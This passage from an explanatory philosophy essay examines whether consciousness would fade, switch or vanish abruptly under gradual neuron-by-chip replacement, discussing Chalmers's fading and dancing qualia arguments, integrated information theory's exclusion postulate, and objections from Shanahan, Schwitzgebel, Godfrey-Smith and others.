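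A field like this could therefore vanish abruptly, but the field would probably affect behaviour too. When neurons synchronise one another, they change the timing of one another's firing. A chip that ignored the field, or failed to contribute to it, wouldn't be a perfect replacement, because the chips would have to preserve the field's effects on the other neurons to keep them firing as before. The flies' oscillations changed with their attention, which also suggests that the oscillations are part of how the brain works.

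A quantity could conceivably reinforce itself without affecting any neuron, as vividness does in Sebastián and Martínez's equation, but nobody has found anything like this in a brain.

### When the highest score decides what is conscious

Integrated information theory suggests how a jump could happen without feedback. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), a conscious system must constrain its own past and future states as a whole. Its integrated information, *φ*, measures how much of this constraint disappears when the system is cut where the cut makes the least difference. Many overlapping groups of neurons in one brain can have some integrated information, but under the theory's *exclusion postulate*, only the group with the most is conscious.

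Suppose that a whole brain starts with a *φ* of 10 and loses 1 each time surgeons replace a tenth of its neurons, while a region they haven't reached stays at 6. The whole brain is the conscious system until they have replaced 40 percent of its neurons. Replacing one more leaves the region with the higher *φ*, so that region alone becomes the conscious system. The numbers are invented, and the switch is an inference from the exclusion postulate. The switch resembles the jump in Landau's theory of phase transitions, where a curve changes smoothly but its lowest point shifts suddenly from one valley to another.

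At the switch, both candidates have a *φ* of 6, so the highest *φ* doesn't jump. But *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) distinguishes *φ* from *Φ*, which measures how much structure the winning system's causes and effects have. The whole brain and the region could have very different values of *Φ*, in which case much of the experience would vanish with a single neuron. (An exact tie is a separate problem. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, found no principled way to resolve ties in an earlier version of the theory.)

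This is the most promising candidate, because every group changes smoothly while consciousness switches abruptly from one group to another. But the region that takes over is conscious too, perhaps vividly, so experience would end abruptly only if tiny conscious systems directly replaced the last large one.

Chips also may not reduce integrated information at all. As Moon and Pae note, the theory doesn't restrict consciousness to particular materials. If each chip physically acts on the same neighbours as its neuron did, most of the brain's causal structure might remain. Shanahan (2015) therefore changes the procedure in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*. Tiny robots send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its output. As the computer simulates more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them.

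Giulio Tononi, who founded the theory, and Christof Koch expect a conventional computer to break up into many small systems with little integrated information. Shanahan concludes that on their view, experience would fade gradually during this procedure. Total integrated information might well decline gradually, but the exclusion postulate also allows sudden switches along the way.

Whether experience fades or switches, the patient's reports stay the same. Shanahan imagines that Tononi unknowingly undergoes the procedure and then sees a scan of his simulated brain. This digital twin could disbelieve the scan, deny being conscious or withdraw his objection to functionalism, the view that the right functional organization is enough for consciousness. Shanahan expects the twin to withdraw the objection. The real Tononi would have to say that the twin is wrong to think himself conscious. Yet both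 say the same things for corresponding reasons, and integrated information plays no part in causing what either says.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) turns this kind of mismatch into a test. A theory counts as false, before any experiment, if replacing one system with another changes all of its predictions about experience but none of the reports. A threshold that depends on anything other than function would fail this test. But the test assumes that reports from both systems are equally good evidence, which someone undecided about Robot has no reason to accept. Still, the test shows that no experiment based on reports could find such a threshold.

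### A threshold in the law itself

A critic could put the threshold in the law that links matter to experience instead of looking for a quantity that jumps. For example, experience might require at least 43 percent living neurons. Chalmers claims only that such views are implausible, so he can't rule this one out, but that isn't a reason to accept it. He compares his thought experiments to Schrödinger's cat, which gave every interpretation of quantum mechanics something to explain without settling which was right.

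The rope's threshold changes with the load, but nothing would explain a threshold at 43 percent. Such a threshold would require a discontinuous law of the kind Chalmers objected to. The scientific cases don't support a law like that, because their jumps arise from smooth laws. Mogensen's appeal to vague boundaries avoids such a law, but only for people who think experience simply is a kind of brain activity.

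### Dancing qualia

Chalmers has another argument, which he considers stronger and which doesn't depend on whether experience would vanish gradually or suddenly. He supposes that a silicon isomorph of him sees blue where he sees red. Somewhere between them there must be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue.

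Surgeons then build a silicon copy of the part that differs and install it as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the chips to the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience of the apple on the desk from red to blue, and flipping it back makes the experience red again. Chalmers calls these changing experiences *dancing qualia*. But both circuits send the same signals, so the person doesn't exclaim, hesitate or form any new judgement. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could fail to notice such a change while paying full attention.

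The argument also applies to Robot. If the series is divided into tenths and experience disappears anywhere in it, at least one of those tenths contains a noticeable loss, and a switch could bring the lost experience back. A critic who proved that experience vanishes at a threshold would still have to explain why nobody notices the loss.

Chalmers admits the argument has gaps. If the backup circuit were half the brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. The argument also doesn't apply if experience depends on a system's history, as it does in the vividness equation. There, restoring experience after a collapse can require switching back a quarter of the brain's neurons, so switching back a tenth wouldn't be enough.

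Chalmers also warns that if experience depends on more than function, everyone's qualia may already be "dancing", or changing unnoticed, because the molecules in a brain change constantly while its functions stay the same. A biological theorist can reply that these changes only replace living material with other living material. Chalmers sees no principled reason to treat replacement with chips differently, but the distinction between living cells and chips seems less arbitrary than he allows.

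### Could such a change go unnoticed?

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. They imagine a man called Bob with a switch between his visual cortex and a silicon copy. When the neurons are connected, they call the whole system CarboBob, who sees a red apple. When the chips are connected, they call it SiliBob, who sees a blue one. To notice a change, either one would need to compare his present experience with the previous one.

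They think memory can't provide this comparison. Remembering how something looked reconstructs the experience, using some of the same mechanisms that produced it, rather than retrieving a stored patch of red. These mechanisms are in the part of the brain that the switch replaces, so SiliBob remembers the apple as blue, just as he sees it now. He would be in the same physical state if the chips had always been connected, and in that case he would have no change to notice.

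This is a good explanation of how the colours could change without Bob noticing. It assumes that noticing a change requires remembering an earlier experience, but people often seem to see a change directly, as when a traffic light turns green. Even so, the brain must register the difference somehow, and Bob's brain has no difference in signals to register. Van Heuveln and colleagues conclude that Chalmers's argument fails, but they do not conclude that his principle is false.

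Their explanation works even better for a switch from experience to none. If SiliBob feels nothing, no one is there to notice that the experience of the red apple has stopped. When the neurons are reconnected, the living cortex reconstructs the missing minute from ordinary memory traces, and Bob remembers a red apple throughout. A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic may notice a gap because memories are missing or the clock has moved on, but Bob notices none because his memories are complete.

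But Bob then has vivid memories of experiences he never had. In a story Shanahan tells, somebody converts Tononi into his digital twin, tortures the twin and then restores the original brain. According to integrated information theory, the twin felt nothing, but Tononi remembers agony. Shanahan then offers him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before his neurons are switched back on. Shanahan doubts that even a committed supporter of the theory would accept. He may be right, but even a small doubt about the theory would be a good reason to refuse, so a refusal wouldn't show that the theory is false.

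An explanation based on introspection doesn't depend on how memory works. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) makes the same objection to dancing qualia that he makes about Joe. A brain module for introspection would get the usual signals from the silicon cortex, so it would give the usual report. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* compares this with looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. Even someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green.

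Perhaps whatever the module registers is automatically what the person experiences. If so, surgeons would have to replace the module itself to change the experience. Schwitzgebel thinks the person still might not notice, because they would have no concept or memory suited to detecting the difference. He compares this to seeing a slightly different shade of maroon after a blink, though he accepts that a change from red to green would be much larger.

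People who think introspection can never be wrong can instead say that Robot's statements about its experience don't come from introspection. The same might then be true of statements by some earlier systems in the series.

This objection seems strong against both of Chalmers's arguments. We trust introspection because it works under normal conditions, and the surgeons have replaced the parts it relies on. But the objection also makes gradual fading easier to accept, since the same failure of introspection would explain Joe's mistakes. A critic who uses it therefore has less need to claim that consciousness is lost suddenly. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers that a silicon isomorph would probably be conscious, but for a different reason. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if, among all the intelligent species that probably exist in the universe, humans happened to have the right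 material for consciousness.

### A prediction about feeling unreal

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, argue that only living systems, which continually produce and maintain themselves, can be conscious. They predict that gradual neuron replacement would cause progressive *depersonalization*, a feeling of detachment from oneself. Thoughts would feel increasingly mechanical or foreign until experience disappeared, while behaviour stayed the same. They hold that a system either is a conscious subject or isn't, but that the richness of its experience can vary, so on their view experience would fade and then end abruptly.

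They cite people with artificial limbs as partial support. Users often find a prosthesis unnatural at first, and one described it as "fitting a dead thing to your live body." But an artificial limb is a poor model for perfect neuron replacement, because it doesn't send the brain the same signals as a living limb and the user can say that it feels wrong.

Bekkers and Ciaunica say that if a patient's behaviour and self-reports remained unchanged after complete replacement, this would count as evidence against their view. In Chalmers's thought experiment, behaviour and self-reports are guaranteed to remain unchanged. When somebody asks Joe whether his thoughts feel foreign, he gives the same answer the original person would give. If real patients reported depersonalization, their chips wouldn't be perfect replacements. Bekkers and Ciaunica's test is therefore useful for real implants, but a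 perfect replacement would produce the evidence against their view whether or not experience survived.

### If perfect replacement is impossible

Several critics doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Cao argues that the brain's functions severely limit what it can be made of, because its metabolism and information processing are intertwined. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them, and some other signals are gases that spread through the tissue. It might be physically impossible to reproduce such interactions quickly enough in so little space.

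Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a digital computation depends on the order of its steps, not on how long they take. Brains may rely on precise timing, continuous electric fields and freely diffusing chemicals, which a digital computer can only approximate. IAI's *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* presents Godfrey-Smith's similar view that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce the brain's electrical oscillations.

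Godfrey-Smith also questions the idea of a perfect functional duplicate, because he thinks functional similarity is always a matter of degree. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the two systems do slightly different things. As surgeons replace more neurons, small differences could add up and experience could change, "First a little, then a lot."

When Godfrey-Smith presented this argument in 2023, Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within a neuron's normal range of variation. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change as they work, so a chip that matches a neuron in one operation may drift away from it over time. This is a fair point about a chip that only imitates a neuron's momentary responses. A better chip would also copy how the neuron changes, but it would be much harder to build.

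Even if these critics are right, they have not refuted the principle of organizational invariance, because it covers only systems that share the brain's organization. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with it. The doubts about digital computation also leave open whether some other artificial material could work in place of neurons. But the critics do give a reason to doubt that the principle will ever apply to a real machine.

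Imperfect chips would also make the scientific cases relevant again. Suppose that in a self-sustaining brain circuit, each unit of activity normally produces 1.2 more, and that chips pass on only 70 percent as much as neurons. If *r* is the fraction replaced, the ratio is

1.2 × (1 − 0.3*r*).

With the weaker chips, the ratio falls to 1 when surgeons have replaced 56 percent of the neurons, and beyond that point small amounts of activity die away. If the chips passed on 90 percent, the ratio would still be 1.08 after the last replacement. Ignition could therefore fail at a definite point in the series with the weaker chips, and if consciousness depends on ignition, experience could vanish there. But the patient would also stop reporting what they saw and heard, as people do when they fall asleep, and Chalmers's principle does not apply to a brain that has stopped working normally.
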